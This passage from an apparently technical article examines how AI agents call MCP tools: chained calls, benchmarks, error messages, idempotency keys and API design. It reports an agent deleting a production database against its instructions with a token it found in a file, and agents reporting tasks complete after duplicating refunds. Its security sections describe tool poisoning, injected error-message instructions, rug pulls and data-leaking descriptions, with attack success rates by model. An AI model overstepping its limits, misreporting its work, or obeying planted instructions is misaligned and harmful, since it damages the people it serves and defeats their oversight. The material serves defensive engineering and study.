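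A separate test had 52 tasks with chains of 2 to 20 calls. Programs scored an average of 18.8 points higher on chains of at least 12 calls, but had no such advantage on short chains. Over all 52 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 80.8% to 96.2% with programs. But seven of the 14 models did worse with them, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for single models are uncertain because there were so few tasks.

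The test also left out the hardest part of a real chain, which is using a result the model couldn't work out in advance. The functions only returned their own arguments, so the models had to work out every intermediate value themselves. A model can do that when one call computes an area and the next one uses it, but not when the next call needs a charge number that only the payments company has. The results therefore show only that newer models can write long sequences of calls correctly.

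For *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, a February study of MCP design choices, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) ran MCP-Bench tasks on ten real servers with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Ordinary calling often took dozens of turns, whereas most programs written by the models finished in one, with fewer tokens and usually in less time. Three GPT-4o judges gave both methods similar quality scores, except on some tasks that spanned three servers. The programs did worse on those tasks, typically because the model had left out a condition and couldn't correct its plan along the way.

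Programs worked better than separate calls when one result led to many independent calls, as with the travel expenses. Separate calls worked better when the agent had to judge each result before deciding what to do next, for example when it searched discussions for relevant posts. Both methods could handle simple chains. The three models are old now, but the difference doesn't depend on how good a model is, because any program has to be written before its results exist.

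A developer can also write the plan in advance. In the system Jacopin and colleagues built, a conventional planner produces a sequence of calls from tasks people have defined. Other software then runs the calls, using placeholders to insert each result into the next one. The same plan always runs the same way, and the language model doesn't have to copy any values. The researchers demonstrated the system on eight public servers for biological data. A shop could do something similar for routine requests like duplicate charges, but somebody would have to define the tasks first.

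### New risks

When an agent calls tools one at a time, the model reads each result before the next step, but when a program calls the tools, its code acts on each result immediately. Felendler and colleagues list 16 kinds of attack against systems that call tools from programs, from misleading text that the agent reads while looking for tools to attempts to break out of the sandbox. They tried four of these attacks in a test environment.

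In one test, a tool returned the wrong person's passkey. The program looked correct, but it used that passkey in the next call and listed the doors that person could open. In another test, a program failed and the agent read the error message to write a new version. A malicious server had put an instruction in that message, and the new program created an unauthorised administrator account. The sandbox didn't prevent either problem, because both programs used only tools they were allowed to use.

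Felendler and colleagues treat these two attacks as specific to programs, but they may also work against agents that make separate calls, which also read error messages and copy values from one call to the next. With separate calls, though, the model or a person who approves each call has a chance to notice something odd in between. The researchers' defences check the code before it runs and the results afterwards. These stopped all four attacks, but nobody tested them against an attacker who knew about them.

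Developers can limit the risk by deciding which tools a program may call. In Anthropic's version, programs can call a tool only if the developer lists them as permitted callers. The shop could allow `get_order` and `txn_list`, which only look things up, and leave out `adj_create`. The model would then see the two charges before it requested a refund, and a person could still approve the payment.

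### Benchmarks with several steps

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026) tests complete chains of tool calls on real MCP servers. People wrote and checked its 1,000 tasks, which use 220 tools on 36 servers. Each task comes with 6 to 37 tools but needs only 2 to 8, and the request doesn't name any of them. Almost all the tasks need at least two servers.

A judging model compares the agent's final answer with a list of facts that a correct answer should contain. Each fact scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and the agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. In one task, a user wants the abstract of a certain paper on advertising and the start date and region of the company's most engaging advertising campaign. GLM-4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in the wrong place and reported that there was no data. It scored 1 on two facts and 0 on three, for an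 average of 0.4. GPT-5 found the right database, identified a three-way tie for first place, and passed.

In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the public ranking by Scale Labs with 88.1%, followed by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error are about two points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Under the same rules, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 69.8%. The ranking doesn't yet include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

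Two other benchmarks from 2026 give much lower scores:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 220 on 36 real servers | The answer contains at least 75% of the expected facts | 88.1% |
| DynamicMCPBench | 750 | Tools from 121 real servers | Every required effect, in all three attempts | 51% |
| VAKRA, tasks with several calls | 869 | Taken from over 8,000 APIs on real databases | The calls retrieve all the necessary information and the answer is correct | 52.4% |

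The scores differ partly because the benchmarks define a pass differently. Under MCP-Atlas's rule, an agent handling a shop refund would get four points out of five for finding the order, listing the charges, identifying the duplicate and emailing the customer. It would pass with 0.8 even if it never issued the refund. Kamiński and colleagues instead check what the agent did, and a task fails if the agent causes a forbidden effect, such as writing to the wrong record.

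DynamicMCPBench may be too strict, however. It replays recorded results to give every model the same conditions, so an agent that takes a new but valid route gets an error. People who reviewed one model's results agreed with the automatic grade in 74% of cases. They confirmed about 95% of the passes, so most of the wrong grades were failures that should have been passes. In 104 of the 750 tasks, even the recorded solution didn't fully meet the requirements, and leaving those tasks out raised every model's score by about six points.

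### What goes wrong

MCP-Atlas (Bandi et al.) automatically assigns each failure to one of 11 causes. Of about 6,900 failures across 20 models, 36.7% involved the tool calls themselves, and the rest involved other mistakes by the model, such as misunderstanding the task or misreading a result.

| Cause | All 20 models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped too early | 18.7% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
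| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% | 23.4% | 13.9% |
| Combined the results wrongly | 12.0% | 19.8% | 25.0% |
| Called no tool | 10.5% | 13.0% | 9.1% |
| Didn't recover from an error | 10.3% | 4.6% | 12.0% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 9.0% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Wrote faulty arguments | 6.9% | 11.6% | 11.8% |

The two newer models rarely stopped early or chose the wrong tool, so other causes made up a larger share of their failures. Both failed more often because of faulty arguments than because of wrong tools. As models get better at choosing a tool, its parameter descriptions may matter more than the sentence about its purpose.

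Only about 16% of all the failures came from wrong tools or faulty arguments, the two causes that better descriptions can most obviously prevent. The share of failures that better descriptions could prevent may be higher, because an agent may also misread a result that nobody has described, or lower, because agents sometimes choose the wrong tool or arguments despite a good description. Better descriptions would help with some failed chains, but they wouldn't stop a model from giving up halfway or adding up the results incorrectly.

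DynamicMCPBench found a similar pattern. Tasks with confusingly similar tools were among the easiest, with an average success rate of about 40%. The hardest tasks required agents to choose among servers and combine several steps, and agents solved only about 14% of them. In these tests, the agents were always shown the tools they needed. When Kamiński and colleagues made agents find the tools among all 1,168 in the catalogue, scores fell by another 16 to 23 points.

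### Merging several steps into one tool

If long chains fail, a provider can shorten them. In *The Tool Abstraction Problem*, the Agentic AI Foundation reports that Sam Partee, head of engineering at Arcade, thinks developers should build tools around tasks instead of turning every API endpoint into a tool. With one tool per endpoint, an agent that needs a list of calendar events may first have to look up the user's identifier. Finding a customer who complained last week and scheduling a follow-up might take five endpoints, but a single tool could do both.

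The article claims that chains of six or more calls fail over half the time, but doesn't name the benchmarks behind this. For a chain of six, the formula above would put the success rate at about 89% per call. The real figure varies widely with the model and the task.

Naik and colleagues offer better evidence, because they built several sets of tools on top of real databases. One set had nine general operations, such as filtering and adding up, which the agent had to combine in about four calls per question. Another had specific endpoints that each answered one kind of question in a single call. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 50% of questions with the general operations and 70.4% with the specific endpoints, even though it had to choose among an average of 116 endpoints. Most of the other models also did better with the endpoints, but one did slightly worse.

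The comparison favours specific tools, because Naik and colleagues designed each endpoint to fit the questions, whereas real customers also ask things nobody planned for. The two sets of questions weren't identical either, so not all of the difference is due to the tools.

At the shop, a developer could combine the five steps of the refund:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_duplicate_charge",
  "description": "Refunds a customer who paid twice for one order. Looks for two completed charges of the same amount within ten minutes, refunds the later one and emails the customer. Returns the amount refunded, or the reason for not refunding. For returned goods or partial refunds, use adj_create.",
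  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The shop's order number, such as 4417."
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The agent now makes one call with one argument, which it can copy from the customer's message. Ordinary code passes on the charge number, converts dollars to cents and checks the status, and a developer can test that code before customers rely on it. If the agent gets 95% of steps right and the code is reliable, the refund succeeds 95% of the time instead of 77%. A person who approves calls can also see what this call is for, which is harder with `adj_create` and a charge number.

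The shop is better placed to build this tool than the payments company, which doesn't have the shop's order numbers or customer email addresses. The payments company could still merge its own steps into a tool that takes a payment reference and refunds the duplicate.

However, a merged tool handles only the cases its developer expected. If a customer's two charges are an hour apart, `refund_duplicate_charge` does nothing, and the agent has to go back to `txn_list` and `adj_create`. The shop therefore needs to keep the smaller tools, and the agent has to distinguish each new merged tool from them. Partee recommends giving an agent no more than about 20 tools, so the shop can't have a special tool for every request. It makes sense to start with common requests that follow the same steps each time and cause real harm when a step goes wrong.

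A merged tool also hides its intermediate steps from the agent. If `refund_duplicate_charge` makes the refund but then can't send the email, and returns only "failed", the agent could tell the customer that no money is coming. The tool should instead return which steps it completed, so the agent knows the customer has the refund but not the email.

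## Failed calls, repeated calls and undeclared side effects

A call can fail even if the agent chose the right tool and filled in every field correctly. The shop's login with the payments company may have expired, the company may limit how many calls it accepts per minute, or the network may lose the request. The agent receives the error as text, like any other result, and has to work out from it whether to repeat the call, change it, use another tool or stop.

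### What an agent does with an error

When a tool call fails, the server can report only the failure, add the cause, or also suggest a next step. Xu and Wu (2026) compared these kinds of error message in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*. They took multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, made one call in each task fail, and continued from the same point with different error messages. Each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, ran 168 such scenarios three times with each message. The models could call the task's tools but had no terminal, browser or clock.

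When the mistake lay in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or a wrong unit, the text hardly mattered. Recovery stayed within four percentage points of the rate for "Operation failed.", presumably because the agent could see its own arguments. For three other failures, the text mattered a great deal. The table shows how often the agents recovered:

| Text after the failure | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
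|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61% | 0% | 59% |
| The cause | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| The cause and general advice, such as "Wait before retrying." | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| The cause and the tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| The cause and a step the agent can't take | 45% | 0% | 8% |

For an expired login, the last row is a terminal command. A developer would run it, but these agents had no terminal. They did have a login tool, but many didn't use it after seeing the command. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell the most, from 75% with the cause alone to 6% with the command. In most of its failures, it left the repair to the user.

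In the rate-limit column, agents did worse when they knew the cause. Those that read only "Operation failed." often tried again, while those that learned of the limit stopped. A second attempt always worked at once in the experiment, but a real server might refuse it, so stopping isn't necessarily a mistake. Nor is it necessarily a mistake to stop when a permission is missing, since somebody may have withheld it on purpose.

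Smaller models also often fail to retry a call after a temporary error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried in at most 37% of cases.

Xu and Wu also collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. Nearly all gave the cause, and 949 gave a next step. Of the 67 steps for credential errors, 62 required a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. None of the 30 steps for rate limits named the call to repeat. AI agents labelled the messages, so the counts may contain errors.

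The payments company can avoid this by naming one of its own tools, which every caller is able to use. Gaikwad (2026), in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*, also recommends separate fields that show whether a retry makes sense and how long to wait. A rate-limit error from `adj_create` could then look like this:

```json
{
  "code": "RATE_LIMITED",
  "detail": "The refund did not go through. Wait 30 seconds, then call adj_create again with the same values.",
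  "retryable": true,
  "retry_after": 30
}
```

The sentence in `detail` repeats what the other fields contain because separate fields can get lost on the way to the model, as Patodiya's tests of client frameworks showed. The shop can't edit the company's messages, but its software can filter them. When Xu and Wu had a small model delete every suggested step before the agent read the text, recovery after the terminal command rose from 45% to 82%. But for rate limits, the same filter would delete advice that agents need.

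### A refund that goes out twice

After a timeout, nobody can tell the agent that the refund didn't go through, because no answer arrives at all. In an invented case, a customer receives a scratched mug in a $38.50 order, and the shop agrees to return $10:

1. The agent calls `adj_create` with an amount of 1000 cents.
2. The payments company sends $10 to the customer's card, but the connection drops before its reply arrives.
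3. After 30 seconds, the shop's software gives the model the text "Request timed out".
4. The agent makes the same call again.
5. The payments company treats it as a new refund and sends another $10.

Refunding the duplicate charge on order 4417 carries less risk, because the company doesn't refund more than the customer paid and would reject a second refund of $38.50 on the same charge. The agent would then see an error even though the first refund had gone through, and might tell the customer that the refund had failed. The limit doesn't stop a second $10 refund, because the total of $20 is still less than $38.50.

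An agent can't tell from a timeout what happened to its request. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, distinguish three possibilities. The table applies them to the $10 refund, where an idempotency key is a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request:

| What happened to the first request | Retry with the same key | Retry without a key | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never ran | $10 | $10 | $0 |
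| It is still on its way | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | $10 | $20 | $10 |

Without a key, a careful agent would call `txn_list` before retrying to see whether the refund is there. This works if the first request has already run or failed for good, but if it is still on its way, the agent finds no refund and sends a second request before the first one arrives.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking closes this gap. Take an agent that always completes the task within a time T when the original request never ran. It can do so only by sending the request again within that time. Now suppose the original is merely slow and runs after a delay δ, where

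δ > T + λ

and λ is the time before a change shows up in lookups. Until the agent sends its second request, everything it sees is the same in both cases. It therefore sends the request in the second case too, and the action happens twice.

If the server guaranteed a maximum delay Δ, the agent could wait for Δ + λ and then check. Li tested this on simulated services. When late requests always ran after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly one execution in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs.

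### What an idempotency key changes

With a key, the server stores the label and the result of the first request. If a request with the same key arrives, the server returns the stored result and moves no more money. Li compared a set of tools of which only a few accepted keys with one where every tool that made a non-repeatable change did. The table shows how often four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, caused a duplicate:

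| Failure | Few tools accept keys | All such tools accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Timeout, request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Timeout halfway through a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Stronger models almost eliminated duplicate calls after a lost reply by themselves. Across six leading models, the duplicate rate in this case was 0.5%, because they usually checked whether the first call had gone through before retrying. Using a stronger model helps less when the first request is still on its way, although GPT-6 Astra's duplicate rate of 25% was much lower than Claude Opus 5.5's 68%.

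Agents attached keys in 98% of runs when every such tool accepted them. None of the 432 late requests that agents repeated with the original key led to a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first call without a key, or had changed the key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1`. The payments company can address both errors in the definition of `adj_create`:

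```json
"idempotency_key": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "A label you make up for each refund. Send it with the first call. If the call times out, repeat it with exactly the same key, and the customer gets only one refund. Use a new key for a new refund. Keys work for 24 hours."
}
```

If the company describes this field only in its developer documentation, the agent has no description of it and can't use it. The company could also make the key required, but that would break existing programs that don't send one.

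The wording matters too, at least for weaker models. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 models a timed-out request, its valid key and a second key that wouldn't protect the retry, with the rules for retries stated in full. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the second key was called a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was called an "Alternative key string". The larger Sol and Terra chose the valid key all 40 times with either label. The test covered only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off. The name "recovery key" also suggests a use after a failure. Still, the payments company would do well to avoid names like `recovery_id` for unrelated fields.

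The shop's software can also create the keys, which takes the job away from the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes them like this:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The key is a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same inputs. Those inputs include the payload, which is the content of the request, and the time, rounded to an interval. If that interval is an hour, a call at 10:59 and its retry at 11:00 get different keys, and the customer gets two refunds. Two genuine $10 refunds on one charge within the same hour get the same key, so the second never goes out. It is safer for the software to create a random key for each refund and store it until the refund is complete.

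Automatic retries without idempotency keys do harm. Many client libraries repeat a timed-out call before the model sees any error. When Li added such a library, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

### Calls that succeed with misleading results

A silent failure is a call that returns no error but leaves the agent with stale, partial or misread data. Stale data often comes from search indexes, which take time to include new records. Li found that when agents checked for their own change after a lost reply, they still caused a duplicate in 13.4% of cases if the lookup lagged behind, compared with 0.8% if it was up to date.

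Stating delays in tool descriptions can reduce duplicate calls. When Li removed all such statements, the overall duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a tool was "not idempotent" didn't help. The rate with the warning was 24%, possibly because an agent can use a stated delay to decide how long to wait, whereas the warning doesn't include a specific action to take.

A lookup tool can make duplicates more common. When a change wasn't safe to repeat, leading models caused duplicates in about 30% of runs if they could check it, but in 13% if they couldn't, because they then usually asked a human operator. The operator was simulated and always knew the truth, so asking staff in a busy shop may not help as much.

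When a tool returns a long list in pages, an agent may mistake the first page for the whole list. If `txn_list` returns the first 20 charges and the duplicate is the 21st, that agent will tell the customer there is no duplicate. Gaikwad recommends including a ready-made link or marker for the next page, which also shows the agent that more results exist. Gaikwad also recommends returning amounts with their currency to prevent misreadings, so `txn_list` would return "38.50 USD" instead of 38.5.

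The agent's final message is a poor safeguard against these problems. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something. The shop should therefore compare the agent's reports with the payments company's records.

### When the interface changes

Descriptions also go out of date, a problem known as drift. Some changes cause an error. For example, if the payments company renames `txn_ref` to `charge_id`, its server rejects calls that use the old name, and the agent can correct the call if the error message includes the new one.

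Other changes cause no error. Suppose the company starts paying refunds into a customer's store balance instead of back to the card. The schema stays the same and every call succeeds, but the tool's description is out of date. The agent, relying on it, tells the customer to expect the money on their card, and the customer waits for a payment that never arrives.

Gaikwad advises providers not to change what an operation does while keeping its identifier, and to automatically compare each new version of the API description with the last one. Such a comparison would catch the renamed field if the company had updated its OpenAPI file, but not the switch to refunding to store balances, because only the code changed. To catch that, the company would need to make a test refund after each release and check where the money went.

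### Undeclared side effects

A tool's description may omit a side effect from the start. The description of `cancel_order`, for example, doesn't mention that the tool refunds every charge on the order. Wang and colleagues count side effects among the information an agent needs to complete its task. An agent can't take an undeclared effect into account or warn the user about it.

An MCP server can provide some of this information separately, in a tool's annotations, which can label the tool as read-only, destructive, or idempotent (safe to repeat). Under the protocol's 2025 schema, a client should assume by default that a tool without annotations may change or destroy data and isn't safe to repeat.

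The server's developer writes the annotations, and the protocol doesn't check them against the code, so they are only as reliable as the server. A client might run read-only tools without asking and request approval for the rest. If the shop had labelled `cancel_order` as read-only by mistake, such a client would send the call before anyone saw it. The labels are also coarse, so a client can't tell from "destructive" that a tool refunds two charges when the customer complained about one.

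Software can use accurate declarations to protect an agent, but this can also make some errors more common. Li built a layer that read each tool's declared properties, attached keys where possible and checked before allowing a retry. With it, the weakest of four models got everything right in 76% of runs, up from 59%. But when requests were still on their way, GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. After being told that the layer would check before any retry, the model asked the human operator less often, even though the check couldn't detect requests still on their way.

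### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder described the deletion in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company, Railway, gave its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

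The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API. The volume held the production database and its backups. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS first fell back on a three-month-old backup, and its customers had to reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

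Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and Crane says its instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the agent generated this explanation after the event, so it isn't a record of how the agent decided.

The bad decision became a disaster because the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web domains, gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway did have tokens limited to a project or an environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. None of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to managing domains.

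Railway's API also deleted the volume at once, whereas the company's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, so people using the dashboard had time to undo a deletion and agents using the API didn't. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now has the same delay.

The description probably contributed least. The agent wrote the request itself instead of going through a tool definition, and the name `volumeDelete` makes clear what the operation does. The agent was apparently wrong about which data the volume contained. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but nothing required the agent to read it. If the API had returned a warning such as "This volume holds a production database and all its backups" before deleting anything, the agent might have stopped.

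Abdelwahab argues that agents can't "go rogue" through Railway's MCP server, because it offers only a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. But an agent with a command line can bypass the MCP server if it finds a more powerful token in a file, as this one did.

### A draft profile for agent-friendly APIs

Gaikwad's document collects many of these remedies in one checklist of recommendations for API providers. It doesn't define a new protocol. It is one person's proposal, which the IETF hosts on its website but hasn't endorsed. The current version, 01, is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 1 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

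Its main idea is that an API should give agents fields they can act on rather than prose they have to interpret. Fields are easier for software to check, but the most effective error texts in Xu and Wu's experiment were ordinary sentences that named a tool. Prose therefore seems to work well when it is specific.

For actions with large or irreversible effects, Gaikwad recommends a dry run, which reports what a call would do without doing it. This could prevent the mistake with `cancel_order`. Asked for a dry run on order 4417, the shop's server might return:

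```json
{
  "dry_run": true,
  "would_change": {
    "order_status": { "from": "paid", "to": "cancelled" },
    "charges_refunded": 2,
    "total_refunded": "77.00 USD"
  },
  "reversible": false
}
```

An agent that wanted to return $38.50 can see from a dry run that `cancel_order` is the wrong tool, even if the tool's description is poor. But the agent has to request the dry run first, and if it is sure of its choice, it may not. The shop can require a dry run by having the server accept a cancellation only with a code from a recent one.

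Gaikwad also suggests giving high-risk operations machine-readable labels and requiring separate confirmation for them. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself and gives typing the volume's name as one example, but an agent could type the name as easily as a person. A text message or email to the owner would be safer, as long as the agent can't read the owner's messages.

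Gaikwad leaves the design of permissions to other standards but favours narrow, short-lived credentials that the owner can revoke. Unlike a description or a rule in a prompt, these work even if the agent misreads everything. An agent whose credential covers only refunds of up to $50 can't delete the shop's customer records. It can still send a $10 refund twice, because both refunds are within the limit, so the shop needs idempotency keys as well.

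## Descriptions written to mislead agents

The payments company described `adj_create` badly by accident, but other publishers may want to mislead an agent. Whoever controls a server can write anything in a tool's description, because MCP doesn't check it against the code. The model then treats that text as guidance about what to do next.

Suppose the shop installs a free server that checks postal addresses. Its publisher could misuse the tool's description in four ways:

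- *False claims*: the description promises something the code doesn't do, so that agents choose the tool.
- *Tool poisoning*: the description contains instructions that steer what the agent does with other tools.
- *A change after approval*: the description is harmless when the shop installs the server, and the publisher replaces it later.
- *Excessive data collection*: the description leads the agent to send more information than an address check needs.

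### False claims

Even after a call, an agent often can't tell that the tool's description was false. To find out how often descriptions and code disagree, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared them for tools on 2,214 servers. They count a tool as inconsistent if

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ stands for what the tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or uploaded data. A tool therefore fails if its function differs from its description or if it has any effect that the description omits.

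Their checking program gives a language model each tool's description and code, then asks separately whether the two agree and whether they conflict, because the framing of a question tends to sway a model's answer. If the answers contradict each other, the program uses a third query to decide. It flagged 1,907 of 17,030 tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common defect, in 35% of the flagged tools, was a description that overstated what the code does.

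The true number of inconsistent tools is probably lower than 1,907. The published error rates imply that, in a test on 400 real tools, the program wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 consistent ones. If it made mistakes as often in the full collection, about a third of the 1,907 flagged tools would be false alarms, and about 8% of all the tools would be inconsistent.

Many mismatches may come from outdated documentation, but some that Shi and colleagues inspected by hand would be useful to an attacker. One tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code placed orders immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

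A description can also attract calls to its tool by exaggerating. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two real servers, Context7 and Exa, that both look up programming documentation. Exa's description praised the tool's quality and strongly encouraged models to use it for any task involving code. Ye and colleagues found that this could lead a model to call Exa's tool even when the user had asked for Context7. They class this as a form of tool poisoning, though a company might have written the same text as ordinary marketing, with no intent to attack.

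### Tool poisoning

A poisoned tool description can work even if the agent never calls the tool. The model reads every loaded definition before it chooses a tool, so an instruction in an address checker's description could affect how the agent handles a refund or which files it opens.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested this on a large scale in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (July 2026). Each agent received a harmless request, five ordinary tools for handling files and web requests, and access to a malicious server. The server's text was written to make the agent send a planted secret to an address the researchers controlled. They tried 45 versions of the attack on 18 models in 12 set-ups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API). The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of cases, excluding errors and skipped runs. The table shows the rates for some of the models.

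| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The researchers' server received the secret in only 12.1% of the attacks counted as successful, and a request without the secret in another 23.0%. In the rest, the agent made a call the attacker wanted but no data left the test, for example because the malicious server only recorded the call. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 only ten times, but in four of those the model identified the text as an injected instruction and still followed it.

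The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. None of the frameworks checks descriptions for instructions, and attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups. Two frameworks stopped more attacks by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 attacks that reused the name of a legitimate tool, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls. Attacks succeeded most often, at 34.4%, in smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code.

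Shaikh and Montaruli built the malicious server themselves. An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, tested 20 agents with 45 real MCP servers. According to Shaikh and Montaruli, the highest attack success rate in MCPTox was 72.8%, but the benchmark counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the tool call, even if nothing executed it.

Such tests measure what happens when an agent encounters a poisoned tool, which may be rare. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched the source code of 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry and found no obvious case of poisoning. The search used fixed patterns, so it would have missed well-disguised instructions. It also left out the third of the registry for which Kraishan couldn't retrieve any code.

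### Changes after approval

A publisher can also replace a tool's description after the tool has passed every initial check, which security researchers call a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also uses the term for changes to a tool's code or its server's address. It notes that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

The public registry doesn't store tool definitions, so checking it wouldn't reveal a new tool description. It does keep old versions of each server's summary, software packages and remote address. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed in meaning or destination while their identifiers stayed the same. In 370 cases, the remote address had moved to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from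 a takeover.

### Leaks through arguments

A remote tool sees only the part of the agent's conversation that the model writes into the arguments. A publisher who wants the rest has to get the model to include it. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tool's description can get the model to do this without an explicit command.

Researchers trained a language model to write names and descriptions for malicious tools. During training on 800 simulated users, the model scored higher when the agent chose its tool and passed on more of the user's data. The resulting text reads like ordinary technical documentation and makes the tool appear to need the extra data.

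To measure how much leaked, Jia and colleagues compared the arguments A with the original text C:

similarity = 1 − Lev(A, C) / max(|A|, |C|)

Lev(A, C) is the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. |A| and |C| are the lengths of the two texts. If a 100-word conversation reaches the tool with ten words replaced, the similarity is 0.9.

The table shows how often agents chose the malicious tool when Jia and colleagues tested it on new simulated users. Each column is for one kind of information the tool was meant to collect.

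| Model | User's request | Conversation history | List of installed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B (used in training) | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

When the three OpenAI models called the tool, they passed on requests and conversations almost word for word, with average similarities between 0.90 and 0.98.

The rate was lower in a test with a commercial agent. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the malicious tool out of 20 in 22 of 100 cases, with an average similarity of 0.77. That is still far above the 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 in the poisoning test. The models and tasks differ, so the gap may have several causes. One may be that Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published ones, which may have been in newer models' training data. A model that resists those attacks may still choose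 a malicious tool if its description contains no suspicious instruction.

### Pinning definitions

The most direct defence against a rug pull is pinning. When the shop approves a tool, the client stores a hash of the tool's definition. If a definition it fetches later has a different hash, the text has changed, and the client blocks the tool until somebody reviews the new text. Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that does this.

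Pinning preserves whatever the shop approved, so it doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start. Pinning also flags legitimate updates. Of the servers in Kraishan's census that changed between versions, at least half changed within a day of their first version. An employee who has to approve a stream of harmless corrections may soon stop reading them.

A publisher can also change a tool's code without changing its description. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes hashing the code and its dependencies too, and checking the hashes before every call. This works for tools on the shop's own computers, but the shop can't inspect what a remote server runs.

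*ProbeID* (2026) repeats the same test requests over time and compares the answers, a method that also suits remote servers. Across 16 servers, seven tools changed behavior although every server's recorded version stayed the same. One of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers are supposed to change, and this kind of check has to allow for that. The method also can't safely test `adj_create`, because each test would issue a refund.

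### Signed identity

A digital signature, like the one in ARD's trust manifest, would stop a stranger from posing as the payments company. But *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a valid signature can also cover hidden code. If the address checker's own publisher is the attacker, the signature will be valid and won't stop the attack.

With a signature, the shop at least knows whom to block or sue. That deters an established company more than someone who can register a new web domain the next day.

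### Scanning descriptions

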